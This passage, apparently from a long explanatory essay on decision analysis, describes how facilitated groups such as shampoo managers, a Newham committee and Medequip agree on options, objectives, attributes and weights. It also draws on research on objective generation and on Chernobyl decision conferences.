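| More free samples | 80 | 60 | 69 |
| New hair products | 0 | 60 | 33 |
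| High-quality product | 30 | 0 | 13 |
| Better distribution | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The facilitator tests such scores by comparing the gaps between them. Carrying on as before scored 60, which put it 60 points above new hair products and 40 below better distribution. The managers had to either accept that the first gap in short-term profit mattered one and a half times as much as the second or change a score. The weights of 80 and 100 meant that the gap between the best and worst options mattered 80 per cent as much for short-term profit as for long-term profit.

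When the managers couldn't agree on a score, the facilitator marked it with a red asterisk and tested other values later. This let the meeting continue without anyone having to pretend to agree.

The managers chose the options and attributes themselves, but the software supplied the weighted average. Phillips doesn't report any discussion of whether it suited them. In Smith and colleagues' terms, the managers had reached policy consensus, but part of their utility consensus came from the choice of tool.

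### When the results feel wrong

Groups rarely accept the first results. The facilitator encourages participants to say when something makes them uneasy, and Phillips (2007), in *Decision Conferencing*, argues that the gap between the model's results and people's intuitions drives the discussion. The model may be wrong because someone misjudged a score or left out an important objective, or the intuitions may be wrong because nobody had noticed a consequence that the model shows.

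Usually the group tries changing the numbers first. When the shampoo managers gave costs and benefits equal weight, the family shampoo came out best, but better distribution came out best if costs had less than 30 per cent of the weight. Several managers thought costs were fairly unimportant and liked the distribution option, but further changes made two other options look reasonable too: carrying on as before, and giving away more samples.

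As they tried these changes, the managers realized that they had to decide how to divide their money between advertising, promotion and distribution. A list of six separate strategies couldn't represent that decision, so they spent the next morning building a resource allocation model. The managers in charge of the three activities each explained what they were doing now and what they would do with more or less money. This produced four levels of distribution, three of promotion and five of advertising, or 60 possible combinations.

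In the new model, the company could get more benefit for roughly the same cost by speeding up distribution, dropping promotion and leaving advertising alone. The managers agreed that their current promotion was feeble and that they should either drop it or do it properly. Instead of just dropping promotion, they then tried a package with faster distribution, heavy free sampling and less frequent advertising. It cost about 4 per cent more than the current plan and was close to the best available for its cost. They liked it, partly for reasons that weren't in the model.

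Phillips gives another example in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, this time of his own mistake. He was helping experts compare agents used to enhance MRI scans. The experts agreed on the data for two favourable and six unfavourable effects, but they couldn't agree on weights, because these depended on the patient. Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient, and they weighted the effects for that one. Then they objected that the model wouldn't apply to many of their patients.

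He realised that he had carried over the idea of an average patient from his work for drug regulators, who make decisions about whole populations, whereas radiologists make decisions about individuals. The experts then described eight types of patient and agreed on a set of weights for each. Their apparent disagreement about numbers had arisen because the model's structure left out the type of patient.

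Some groups may be more willing than others to revise their model's structure. Stuart Wooler, a researcher at LSE, compared 45 decision conferences for the 1990 report. After seeing the first results, senior executives restructured their models about twice as often as general managers, who mostly changed scores and weights. Most of the conferences came from one electronics company and one food company, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, facilitators should ask less senior groups directly whether the model has the right parts.

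### Agreeing on a way forward

A conference ends with a list of actions that participants can start on when they return to work. The shampoo group agreed on three. The advertising agencies had to cut their budgets by 10 per cent and propose how to do it. The promotion manager got twice his previous budget and two weeks to submit a new campaign. The distribution manager had to produce a plan for faster and better distribution. The company put all of this into effect within a month.

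Giving named people specific tasks tests whether they agree, because someone who has accepted a general conclusion may still object to doing the work. The final plan differed from the model's package, which cut advertising costs by about 23 per cent. Phillips doesn't explain the difference or say what the agencies thought of the cut. The managing director could presumably have imposed the cut on the agencies, so the company's quick action doesn't show that everyone agreed.

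Rouwette and Franco describe a conference that ended less neatly. In August 2006, a committee responsible for reducing teenage pregnancies met in the London borough of Newham to choose which projects to fund. An earlier session had run out of time before the members agreed on how to measure benefits, so the committee's coordinator and the facilitators chose the measures themselves. They also drew up a list of 28 projects in advance. Only four members of the intended team came, and only the coordinator had taken part in every earlier stage.

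The members checked that they understood the benefits, and they redefined some of the projects. But scoring lasted until about three in the afternoon, when one member had to leave, and they had only about half an hour left to explore the results. They had to drop a planned session on new options and a second round of modelling.

The committee expected its budget to fall by about half. At that level, the set of projects offering the best value for money excluded most of SHiNE, a group of clinical services that was an important part of the committee's identity. This shocked the team, and the members discussed it intensely and adjusted the model. At a later budget meeting, however, the committee decided to keep funding the services, partly with money from elsewhere. The model may have lacked an attribute for something the members valued in SHiNE, or they may have been unwilling to accept an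 unwelcome result. A second round might have shown which explanation was right.

### When is the model good enough?

Phillips recommends that a group stop revising its model when it is requisite, meaning sufficient to resolve the problem. Two signs of this are that working on the model no longer gives the participants new intuitions about the problem and that the decision-maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do.

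Phillips arrived at the second sign through Robb Wilmot, managing director of ICL in the early 1980s. Wilmot expected computers to become commodities, which few people believed at the time, and had to decide how to divide £200 million among alternatives to mainframes. Phillips ran a decision conference for him and his colleagues, and a few days later Wilmot came to LSE to explore the model further.

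He questioned some of the judgements the group had agreed on, and Phillips typed in the changes. Wilmot disliked the first result, so they went back to the original model and tried other changes, some of which looked better and some worse. Suddenly he told Phillips to close the computer, because he now knew what to do. "I get to try out the future before I have to live it!" he said.

Phillips never found out what Wilmot decided. He thinks Wilmot probably had a plan in his head, since he didn't have to commit all the money at once and could use early research to guide later choices.

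The two signs don't always appear together. Wilmot's group had agreed on a model and gone home while he still had doubts. He resolved them by testing changes to the group's judgements without his colleagues, so his plan may not have been based on what they had agreed. A manager could also feel ready to act while the rest of the group still has objections.

Both signs also describe people's states of mind. A group may run out of new intuitions because it is tired, and a manager may feel relieved by a bad plan. Phillips claims only that a requisite model is good enough for the people responsible to move on, not that it is optimal. Showing whether they then make better decisions takes separate evidence.

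### Trying out the future

Phillips calls the model a *transitional object* to explain why Wilmot found the exercise so useful. The term comes from psychoanalysis, where it describes something, such as a blanket, that comforts a child who is getting used to being apart from its mother. Phillips draws on Harold Bridger, who thought that people going through a change need time, space and some form of "cover" under which they can safely explore a new relationship with the outside world. A decision conference provides the time and space, and the facilitator and the model provide the cover.

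Wilmot could try an allocation, dislike it and undo it without spending money or committing himself in front of his colleagues. Members of a group can test an opponent's assumption without conceding that it is right. The model also records more judgements than anyone could hold in mind at once. When it has served its purpose, the group can throw it away or keep it to monitor progress.

Phillips bases this account on more than 50 years of practice, but it would be hard to test. A simpler explanation is that Wilmot was learning which assumptions affected the result, as he might have done with any calculator. Phillips also claims that the model helps people tolerate anxiety while they think. This could be true, but Wilmot's remark fits either explanation.

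### What the facilitator does

Phillips takes his idea of the facilitator's job from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who distinguished three ways a consultant can help a client. An *expert* supplies information, a *doctor* diagnoses the problem and prescribes a solution, and a *process consultant* helps clients solve the problem themselves.

A large British organisation tried two approaches in the 1980s when deciding whether to build a new factory. It first hired consultants who interviewed key people, went away to build a model, and returned to present their recommendation. The organisation felt that they hadn't dealt with the underlying problem. Phillips then ran a decision conference. The participants built a model in which the weights depended on how the market for their main product developed, and they decided to refurbish an existing factory instead, which the organisation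 soon did. Phillips credits the change of approach, though the participants also benefited from information that the first consultants had gathered.

As a process consultant, the facilitator keeps time, asks questions and brings people back to the subject when they drift towards something more comfortable. The facilitator shouldn't contribute opinions about the decision, though the group's leader can. The facilitator also shouldn't interpret anyone's behaviour, because people haven't come for therapy and are likely to resent it.

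Phillips was once in a room with drug development leaders who were arguing over a limited budget. Two of them were standing and shaking their fingers at each other across a table. He asked everyone to stop working on the budget and discuss how well they were working on it, leaving it to them to say what was wrong. "Not very well," someone said. After 10 or 15 minutes, they returned to the budget and worked constructively.

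It is hard to guide a discussion without affecting its content. The facilitator's question about the advertising money changed what the shampoo managers were deciding, and the choice of model form determined which comparisons they could make. Rouwette and Franco acknowledge that the facilitator probably had too much influence on the first draft of Newham's benefits. *A reconceptualisation of Decision Conferencing* (2003) argues more broadly that the modelling is based on decision theory but the facilitation is "seriously under-theorised", so what happens in the room depends on each facilitator's own assumptions about groups. Two facilitators working with the same people on the same problem could therefore produce different structures.

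### How similar processes differ

Rouwette and Franco compare decision conferencing with two other facilitated processes, in which groups agree on different things first. In *group model building*, participants draw a diagram of the causes and feedback loops that explain how a system has behaved. In *group causal mapping*, they link the issues that concern them as means and ends, and goals and options emerge from the map.

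The *dialogue decision process*, which decision analysts developed for large companies, divides the work between a board with the authority to decide and a team that does the analysis. The board and the team meet at set points, and the board approves each stage before the team starts the next.

| Process | What people agree on first | When they agree on options | When numbers come in |
|---|---|---|---|
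| Group model building | Which factors cause which | After they understand the system | If they turn the diagram into a simulation |
| Group causal mapping | How issues lead to one another | As the options emerge from the map | When they set priorities, if they use ratings |
| Decision conference | The problem, then options and objectives | Before scoring, with later revisions | During the same meeting |
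| Dialogue decision process | The scope of the decision | At a separate meeting, before the analysis | After the board has approved the options |

Group model building comes closest to what Smith and colleagues call structural consensus, because participants spend most of their time on what affects what. A typical decision conference concentrates on options and objectives and gives much less attention to how the factors behind them are related. The dialogue decision process gives the board time to reflect between stages, but the board may take weeks to find out that the structure was wrong, whereas the shampoo group found out overnight.

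Groups can also combine these processes. In Newham's earlier session, causal mapping helped the members understand the problem and identify goals. But they found it hard to turn a map of connected issues into a short list of benefits they could score, and they were still working on the list when the session ended.

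## How does a group settle which options to compare?

The shampoo managers went from one course of action to six options and then to 60 combinations, and could have kept adding more, so reaching policy consensus partly means agreeing on which options to leave out.

### What can go on the list

Smith and colleagues describe several limits on the options that a group can agree to examine.

Some options are logically impossible. A council can't base this autumn's school meals policy on this winter's hospital admissions, because it won't have the figures yet. The law also limits the options, so in the county council's case Smith and colleagues include only lawful ways of carrying out central government's cuts to services for needy and vulnerable residents. Members must also find each option acceptable, at least enough to tolerate seeing it analysed.

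Finally, an option must be specific enough for experts to predict its effects. Smith and colleagues reproduce a sample output from RODOS, a European decision support system for nuclear emergencies. The output compares four ways of protecting the same 706,000 people.

| People relocated | People protected by other means | Fatal cancers averted | Cost (billions of roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 706,000 | 0 | 3,200 | 28 |
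| 160,000 | 546,000 | 1,700 | 17 |
| 20,000 | 686,000 | 650 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 703,000 | 380 | 14 |

"Relocate the people most at risk" could describe any of the last three rows. Relocating 160,000 people instead of 20,000 averts 1,050 more deaths for an extra 2 billion roubles. Relocating everyone averts another 1,500 deaths for a further 11 billion. A group that listed only the largest and smallest relocations would not see that the first increase averts more deaths per rouble than the second.

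Smith and colleagues use the term decision *rules* because an option can respond to later information. The council could raise eligibility for a year, then keep the change if malnutrition admissions fell and reverse it if they didn't. Allowing such responses adds many options. Suppose the council picks one of three eligibility levels now and picks again next year, after learning whether admissions fell. A complete plan sets one level for now and one for each of the two possible findings, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. In nine of them, next year's level is the same whatever the finding, so a list of fixed policies would leave out the other 18. Some of those may be easier to agree on, since a councillor who opposes a permanent change might accept a reversible one.

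### What is given, what is open and what can wait

A *decision hierarchy* sorts decisions into those the group must take as given, those it will make now and those it can leave for later. McNamee and Celona (2008) call these policy, strategy and tactics in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*. By "policy" they mean a decision that someone higher up has already made, nearly the opposite of what Smith and colleagues mean by the word.

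McNamee and Celona illustrate the method with Medequip, a medical equipment company that had just bought a smaller firm and turned it into its Diagnostics Division. The division sold two bedside instruments for monitoring blood. DiagStatic was losing customers fast and needed a radical redesign, while DiagRF still sold reasonably well but would benefit from an upgrade. The division had the staff to develop only one new product at a time, and its budget request was due in two weeks. People kept suggesting other ideas: asking for enough money to develop both products, buying a replacement for DiagStatic from a small company, selling the consumables that the instruments used, or adapting an operating-room device to do both jobs.

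Laura, the head of the division, listed with a facilitator what she thought were the givens. The division could develop at most one new product, couldn't buy a design from another company and couldn't enter the consumables market. She checked with headquarters, which confirmed most of the list. The open decision was what to develop, and the team could decide later how much detail to go into.

McNamee and Celona write that groups too often begin with how to do something and neglect the question of what they should do. A facilitator who moves the "how" questions to the bottom level has to be tactful, because they may be somebody's main area of expertise.

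The top level carries more risk because a mistaken given removes options before anyone has compared them. SmartOrg's *Decision Hierarchy and Strategy Table*, a guide from the company that publishes the book, advises a team that is unsure about an important given to assume one for now and verify it later. Its examples of givens include a ban on joint ventures and a $5 million limit on development costs. The analysis sometimes shows that a given makes no sense, which SmartOrg believes may be the most valuable result.

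### Building strategies from a table

Once a group knows which decisions are open, it can combine them in a *strategy table*. Each column covers one *decision area*, an aspect of the problem on which the group has to choose, and lists the possible choices. A strategy takes one choice from every column.

The Medequip facilitator built the table with two development engineers, the head of manufacturing and the head of sales and marketing. Four of the table's decision areas were the new product's competitive advantage (two choices), how it would produce graphics (three), its target price (four) and whether to adapt the operating-room device (two). These four areas alone give 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations, not counting the choice of which product to develop.

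Nobody could analyse every combination, so McNamee and Celona recommend developing three to five strategies that differ significantly. The group starts each one from a theme or from a choice in an important column, then works across the table. One strategy should describe what would happen if the group did nothing new. The Medequip team settled on three:

- sell both existing instruments for as long as possible, then discontinue them
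- upgrade DiagRF and leave DiagStatic as it is
- redesign DiagStatic completely and keep DiagRF on the market for as long as feasible

Large studies can begin with 40 or 50 columns. People drop many once they try to fill in whole strategies, because some turn out to be tactical and others follow from a choice in a more important column.

The method still leaves most combinations unexamined. McNamee and Celona accept this because they treat the strategies as a first sample. Once the team understands why one strategy does better than another, it can refine the best one, perhaps by borrowing from the others. This works only if the sample is varied enough. To counter what they call tunnel vision, McNamee and Celona suggest that people imagine looking back on the decision from retirement.

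### Ruling out combinations

People using a strategy table must notice for themselves when two choices can't go together. The *analysis of interconnected decision areas* makes that check systematic. It is part of the *strategic choice approach* to planning, which John Friend and Allen Hickling developed in the 1960s and 1970s through research projects on public policy in several countries (Hobbs, 2023).

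The Strategic Choice Approach has four linked modes: shaping, designing, comparing and choosing. RealKM's *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies* lists the questions for each. In shaping, people ask what choices they face and where to focus. In designing, they ask what options they have and how these can combine. They then compare the likely effects and their own preferences, and finally choose how to move forward and what to do about the main uncertainties.

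Decision-area analysis belongs to designing. Georgiou, Heck and Mrvar (2018), in *The Analysis of Interconnected Decision Areas*, describe its rules, which amount to three steps:

1. List the decision areas and the mutually exclusive choices in each.
2. Mark every pair of choices from different areas that can't go together.
3. List the combinations that take one choice from each area and contain no marked pair.

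Suppose the council widens its school meals decision to four areas. The choices are invented.

| Eligibility | Funding | School holidays | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | No new money | Nothing | Families apply |
| Leave unchanged | Money from other departments | Food vouchers | Schools enrol pupils automatically |
| Lower | A grant | Holiday clubs with meals | Council staff visit families |

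Four decisions with three choices each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The council can't raise eligibility without new money, so it marks "raise eligibility" and "no new money" as incompatible. That pair could go with any of three holiday choices and any of three enrolment choices, so it appears in 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Removing those leaves 72.

Holiday clubs also need new money, so the council rules out pairing them with the "no new money" option. Nine combinations contain that pair, but the council has already removed the three that raise eligibility, so six more go and 66 remain. If the same staff would run the clubs and visit families, the council rules out that pair too. Three of its nine combinations have no new money and are already gone, so this removes another six and leaves 60.

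To find every conflict, the council has to check 54 pairs, which is only slightly less work than inspecting all 81 combinations. But with six areas of three choices each, there are 135 pairs and 729 combinations.

Georgiou and colleagues rework a town-planning example from Friend and Hickling. Its decision areas are the life of a district (10, 20 or 40 years), the location of shops (three sites), the line of a road (north or south) and the use of a central site (industry, housing or open space). Ten pairs of options are incompatible, which leaves nine of the 54 possible combinations. Seven of these schemes use the northern road and two use the southern. Both southern schemes put the shops on the same site and use the central site as open space, so a committee that chose the southern road would also settle both of those questions, perhaps without realising it. Only one of the nine schemes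 puts industry on the central site.

Friend and Hickling work with a reduced set of areas so that the group can follow the discussion. Georgiou and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds every feasible combination however many areas there are, and they warn that dropping an area can mislead. In the planning example, leaving out any of the other three areas would hide how tightly they constrain the industrial site.

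The technique also has limits that an algorithm can't remove. Georgiou and colleagues cite the design researchers Smith and Morrow, who suspected that people often don't know enough about incompatibilities when they have to decide. Marking incompatible pairs also can't represent conflicts that arise only among three or more choices, such as when a council can afford any two of three projects but not all three.

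### Options first or objectives first?

These techniques help a group organise options, but people still have to think of them. Many accounts of decision-making put this step first. A text from the National Academies Press, for example, describes a typical model in which people identify all the relevant courses of action and then consider their consequences.

Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), called this order backwards. He argued that people react to a problem by comparing fixed choices and neglect the objectives that give the decision its meaning. He advised them to first work out what they want, then look for actions that would achieve it. A council that starts from eligibility has three options to compare, but if it started from reducing malnutrition, it might also think of holiday clubs or cookery classes.

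An early experiment bears on Keeney's claim that starting from options narrows people's thinking. In *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999), two groups drew up objectives for the same decision, one starting from values and the other from alternatives, with 14 independent assessments for each. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) report that the value-focused approach gave a more inclusive picture of the decision. They separately found that people overlook nearly half of their own objectives.

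Starting with options can also make sense. Sometimes other people have already fixed them, as when a council has received three bids for a contract. Concrete options can also help members discover what they care about. Barons and colleagues add that a group needs to model only the features that might distinguish one candidate policy from another, and it can't identify these until it has some candidates. Their work in Warwickshire nevertheless began with broad objectives.

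Other practitioners start elsewhere. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips says that a model can start from whichever feature is causing the difficulty, whether that is too many options, conflicting objectives or uncertain events. In *Integrating modes of policy analysis and strategic management practice* (2008), Eden, Ackermann and colleagues describe a process that typically begins with the people who can affect a strategy's success. Participants then map the issues that worry them, and goals emerge from the map. The group tests draft policies in a simulation only later.

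### Do objectives help people think of options?

Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, ran five studies of decisions that were personally important to the participants. In the first, where the full range of options wasn't obvious, participants identified fewer than half of their options. The ones they missed were as good, on average, as the ones they found. In the other four studies, using objectives to stimulate participants' thinking increased both the number and the quality of the options they created, and the results were highly statistically significant.

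Suppose a person has ten worthwhile options but thinks of only four, effectively at random. The chance that the four include the best option is 40 per cent, but the best of them will rank about 2.2 on average, where 1 is the best of the ten. If prompting brings the number up to eight, the chance rises to 80 per cent and the average rank improves to about 1.2. In this simple model, overlooking options therefore matters mainly when the best one is much better than the runners-up.

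*Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016) found that experience and prompting each improved the quality of the options people created. Prompting helped at every level of experience, partly by making people consider more objectives. In some decisions, prompting could substitute for experience, which takes far longer to acquire.

These are good reasons to use objectives when looking for options, but they don't show that every group has to start with objectives. A group could write down the options it already has in mind, agree on its objectives, then ask what else might achieve each one. That would meet much of Keeney's concern without asking people to forget the proposals they came to discuss. The gain may also be smaller in a group, where one member can supply an option that another has missed.

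### Examining an option you oppose

At Medequip, Laura doubted that the operating-room device was relevant, because such devices were expensive and would never be available at the bedside. She left its column in the table anyway so that the team could discuss the idea before dismissing it. McNamee and Celona's descriptions of the three strategies don't mention the device, so including it in the table didn't guarantee it a full comparison.

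A member who opposes an option can have good reasons for wanting it analysed. If it does badly, its supporters can't complain that nobody looked at it, and if it does well, the opponent can see which judgements led to that result and challenge them.

Opponents also have reasons to be wary. An option may gain respectability from appearing beside serious alternatives, and it can change how the others compare. Suppose the council is choosing between raising eligibility and leaving it unchanged. Raising it costs more but leads to 200 malnutrition admissions a year instead of 220. The council scores both attributes from 0 to 100, as the shampoo managers did, and gives health 55 per cent of the weight and cost 45 per cent. Someone adds a plan to replace meals with vouchers, which costs the same as leaving eligibility unchanged but leads to 300 admissions. The health scale now runs from 300 admissions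 to 200, so leaving eligibility unchanged scores 80 on it instead of 0.

| Option | Original comparison | Vouchers added, same weights | Vouchers added, weights reassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 55 | 55 | 86 |
| Leave unchanged | 45 | 89 | 83 |
| Vouchers | – | 45 | 14 |

With the old weights, adding a plan that nobody wants reverses the order of the other two. Those weights are now wrong, because the weight on health was set for a gap of 20 admissions and the gap is now 100. Health should therefore count five times as much relative to cost. That makes the weights about 86 per cent for health and 14 per cent for cost, and raising eligibility comes out ahead again. A group that adds an option after weighting has to check whether the ranges have changed.

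### Who controls the list

Removing options can decide a result just as effectively. Before the four-person team at Medequip met, Laura had set givens that ruled out developing both products, buying a design and selling consumables. This was probably sensible, since she had a deadline and had checked with headquarters, but the team couldn't recommend any of the three. Higher authorities often set such limits. Open Education Alberta notes in its account of structured decision making that they often determine a plan's purpose in advance. Options can also be missing because the people who would have suggested them weren't invited.

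People can also control which options are compared through what looks like a technical judgement. In the council's decision-area analysis, an opponent of raising eligibility could, without arguing against examining it, persuade colleagues to mark it as incompatible with each of the three sources of funding. Those three marks would remove all 27 combinations that include it. A facilitator can guard against this by asking whether each marked pair is impossible or merely unattractive, and by recording who ruled it out and why. McNamee and Celona add that others must be able to see that the facilitator is neutral.

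Leaving out one option can change a group's decision. Suppose the three councillors who disagreed about the weight on health each vote according to their own expected utilities, and the chair has ruled that the council must change something, so they can only raise or lower eligibility. Two of the three prefer lowering it, one of them by only 0.510 to 0.490, so lowering wins. If the list had also included leaving eligibility unchanged, that option would have beaten each of the others by two votes to one. McNamee and Celona's advice to include a strategy of doing nothing new would have kept it on the list.

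## How does a group agree on attributes and the form of its utility function?

After agreeing on its options, a group still has to agree on what would make one better than another. Barons and colleagues describe the usual route, in which a facilitated discussion first produces broad objectives and the group then negotiates a set of attributes that capture them. After that, the group has to agree on how the attributes combine.

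### Ends, means and double counting

Councillors asked why they care about school meals will probably give a mixed list of objectives, such as more children eating a proper lunch, fewer ill children, better exam results and lower spending. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, distinguish *fundamental objectives*, which people want for their own sake in the decision at hand, from *means objectives*, which matter because they help to achieve something else. The same objective can be either. Knowledge, for example, is a means objective for someone who studies only to earn more but a fundamental objective for someone who enjoys knowing things.

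A facilitator can find out which it is by asking whether more lunches would still be worth paying for if health and exam results stayed the same. If everyone says no, lunches are a means. They are still useful in the search for options, since the council can ask what else would get children to eat lunch, but they shouldn't be a separate attribute in the utility function.

If two attributes cover the same benefit, the council counts it twice. Suppose raising eligibility scores 100 on health and 0 on cost, and leaving it unchanged scores 0 and 100. With equal weights, the options tie at 50. If the council adds lunches eaten as a third attribute, with the same weight and the same scores as health, raising eligibility wins by 67 to 33, even though the council has no new information about the meals.

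### Making the measures exact

Each attribute must also pass the *clarity test*, which means that people could later establish its value without arguing about what it meant. Decision analysts often imagine asking a clairvoyant who can see the future but won't interpret anything. To say how many people will have a poor diet next year, the clairvoyant would need to know what counts as poor, which people to include and how long a bad diet has to last. The clairvoyant could immediately give the narrower count mentioned earlier, of hospital treatments for malnutrition.

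A measure based on hospital visits could be exact enough to pass the clarity test and still miss most of what worries the council, because a child may go hungry all year without ever going to hospital.

The Warwickshire officials had to accept some compromise of this kind, because nobody in the UK measured household food poverty directly. They needed substitutes that they could measure and that fell within their own responsibilities. Over a series of decision conferences, they chose three attributes that they expected food poverty to damage, and added cost because any remedy would use up money and staff. Further discussion produced these measures:

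| Attribute | Measure | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | Results in national tests at age 11 and in GCSE exams at 16 | Pupils entitled to free school meals do worse on average, and qualifications go with jobs and earnings |
| Health | Hospital admissions with a diagnosis of malnutrition, and deaths to which malnutrition contributed | Hospital and death records already hold the figures |
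| Social cohesion | Riots, criminal damage and looting in the crime statistics | Food riots are rare but costly, and the council wants to avoid them |
| Cost | What councils must spend to introduce and maintain the policy | The council can measure it directly |

Barons and colleagues suggest estimating the cost of disturbances from the damage done in past riots. The council would then have to decide whether to count that damage under cohesion or under cost, because counting it under both could lower an option's score twice.

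The other difficulty is that the policy can change whom a measure covers. The Department for Education counts pupils as disadvantaged if they are in care or have been eligible for free school meals at any time in the past six years. Suppose 100 pupils are in this group and 40 of them pass their exams. Widening eligibility brings in 50 slightly better-off pupils, of whom 30 pass. The group's pass rate rises from 40 to 47 per cent, although no pupil has done better. Leonelli and colleagues avoid the problem by using the percentage of all pupils who pass.

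A group may not notice such problems on the first day, so Barons and colleagues recommend starting with simple measures and revisiting them after discussing the underlying science, economics or sociology.

### Objectives that nobody mentions

Refining a list of objectives doesn't reveal what is missing from it. To test how much people leave out, Bond and colleagues asked students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important personal decision, then showed them a master list of about 30. The students ticked the objectives that were relevant to them and marked the ones they had already written down in some form.

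| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA course (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The missing objectives mattered to the students. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 35 per cent had failed to list their most important objective and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students, who were making a real decision and had a week to think about it, rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for those they had listed.

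People may tick items on a list merely to seem thorough. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that people ticking items for that reason wouldn't rate them so highly. The researchers also didn't separate means from ends, which is a bigger problem for anyone building a utility function. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student may want the first only because it helps with the second. The number of missing attributes is therefore probably smaller than the number of missing objectives. Bond and colleagues also had no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

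They found the same pattern at Seagate Software, which its parent company had assembled from about a dozen firms. Keeney began working with Seagate Software in 1995. He interviewed 12 executives separately for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists of objectives to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The executives had named an average of 14 objectives each, or 36 per cent. Only one had named more than half, and only one had mentioned being a good corporate citizen.

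The published tally also gives a rough estimate of how much a group helps. Four of the 12 executives picked at random would together have named about 31 of the 39 objectives on average, and six about 35. These estimates overstate a group's coverage, because the list can't include anything that all 12 overlooked. They also assume that people answer separately, as they did for Keeney. In a meeting, the first few suggestions might lead everyone else in the same direction.

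In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for remedies. In their largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts.

| Prompt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you have missed | 0.55 |
| People usually list less than half of their objectives, so add any more | 2.77 |
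| The same message, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| The same message, asking for at least three more | 3.08 |
| The same message, asking for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The same message, asking for at least nine more | 4.87 |

Asking people to check their lists of objectives had almost no effect. They did much better when told that their lists were probably incomplete, and better still when given a demanding target. The objectives they added were about as important to them as their original ones.

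Giving examples was less helpful. In another experiment, with 158 MBA students, those who saw four sample objectives at the start later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who saw none. A facilitator who opens with a ready-made list of criteria may therefore narrow the discussion.

Bond and colleagues advise each member of a group to list objectives alone and then try to double the list before any discussion. Members can then take turns offering one objective at a time until all have been shared, and merge those that mean the same thing.

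### Merging the lists of people who disagree

Opponents can merge their lists too. For *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives*, Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt (1987) interviewed leading representatives of nine organisations, including the Catholic and Lutheran churches, the trade union federation, the main industrial association and a nature society. The researchers built a value tree for each organisation and then combined the nine into one. They wanted a comprehensive and politically legitimate list of criteria for judging energy systems. In a longer account in German, *Sozialverträglichkeit von Energieversorgungssystemen*, Keeney, Renn and colleagues explain that the criteria would help identify which energy scenarios different social groups found more or less desirable.

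Copying several trees into one can repeat the same objective. Suppose an industrial association wants cheap energy so that firms can export, a union wants it to protect jobs, and a church wants it so that poor households can heat their homes. If the analyst copied all three trees, low prices would appear three times. A better combined tree would contain exports, jobs and cold homes, with low prices as a means to all three.

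The organisations can agree on such a tree even if they disagree about the weights. An industrialist who doesn't care about the landscape, for example, can leave it on the tree and give it no weight. Leaving a criterion out is more serious, because then nobody can give it any weight. So a group that is unsure about a criterion should usually keep it, provided it doesn't repeat another one. The group still needs to check how the tree is arranged, since the way it divides up the attributes can affect the weights people give them.

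Changing the weights can't resolve some objections. Argyris and French (2017), in *Nuclear Emergency Decision Support*, point out that many people find it impossible to put a value on a life, or refuse to. Someone who won't trade lives for money at any rate is objecting to the weighted sum itself.

The leaders of an organisation may also not want the same things as the people they represent. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel asked the public directly, at two "public value forums" in West Germany. The forums combined focus groups with formal questions about trade-offs, partly to see whether laypeople could express their values for energy policy in this form.

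Analysts still distinguish shared objectives from separate preferences. In a later German project, *Using Value-Focused Thinking and Multicriteria Decision Making to Evaluate Energy Transition Alternatives*, stakeholders and energy experts developed a common set of objectives. The researchers then assessed the participants' preferences about those objectives to compare four ways of changing the country's energy system by 2030.

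### What cost-benefit analysis missed at Chernobyl

In the West German study, the analysts set out to collect everyone's criteria. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, analysts already had a standard list, but decision conferences showed that it was too short.

The International Chernobyl Project began in 1990, after the Soviet authorities asked for an international investigation of the accident's consequences, according to *Towards a shared understanding* (1992). Argyris and French trace the request to public protests against a proposed recovery plan, the "35 rem" strategy, named after a unit of radiation dose. As part of the project, analysts held five decision conferences to find out what had driven the choice of protective measures in the affected parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Many government officials and other official stakeholders took part, but members of the public did not.

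The participants built simple models with several attributes. These showed that decision-makers had been balancing costs against the direct effects of radiation, illness caused by stress, and the acceptability of measures to different groups of the population. Conventional cost-benefit analysis did not take the last two into account.

Stress was a large omission, since Argyris and French report that its effects on health were of the same order as those of the radiation. Ten years after the accident, estimates suggested that stress-related illness affected more than two-thirds of people in the contaminated areas of Belarus. Including stress could change a ranking in either direction, because people may suffer from losing their homes or from staying in a place they believe is dangerous.

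European governments had meanwhile reacted to the accident in different, often conflicting ways, which confused the public. Several institutes therefore began work on RODOS as a shared support system. Smith and colleagues say the five conferences persuaded its developers to include methods for handling many criteria. Leonelli and Smith, in *Using Graphical Models and Multi-attribute Utility Theory for Probabilistic Uncertainty Handling*, describe the system's three parts. One forecasts how contamination will develop, another works out possible countermeasures and their effects, and the last ranks the countermeasures.

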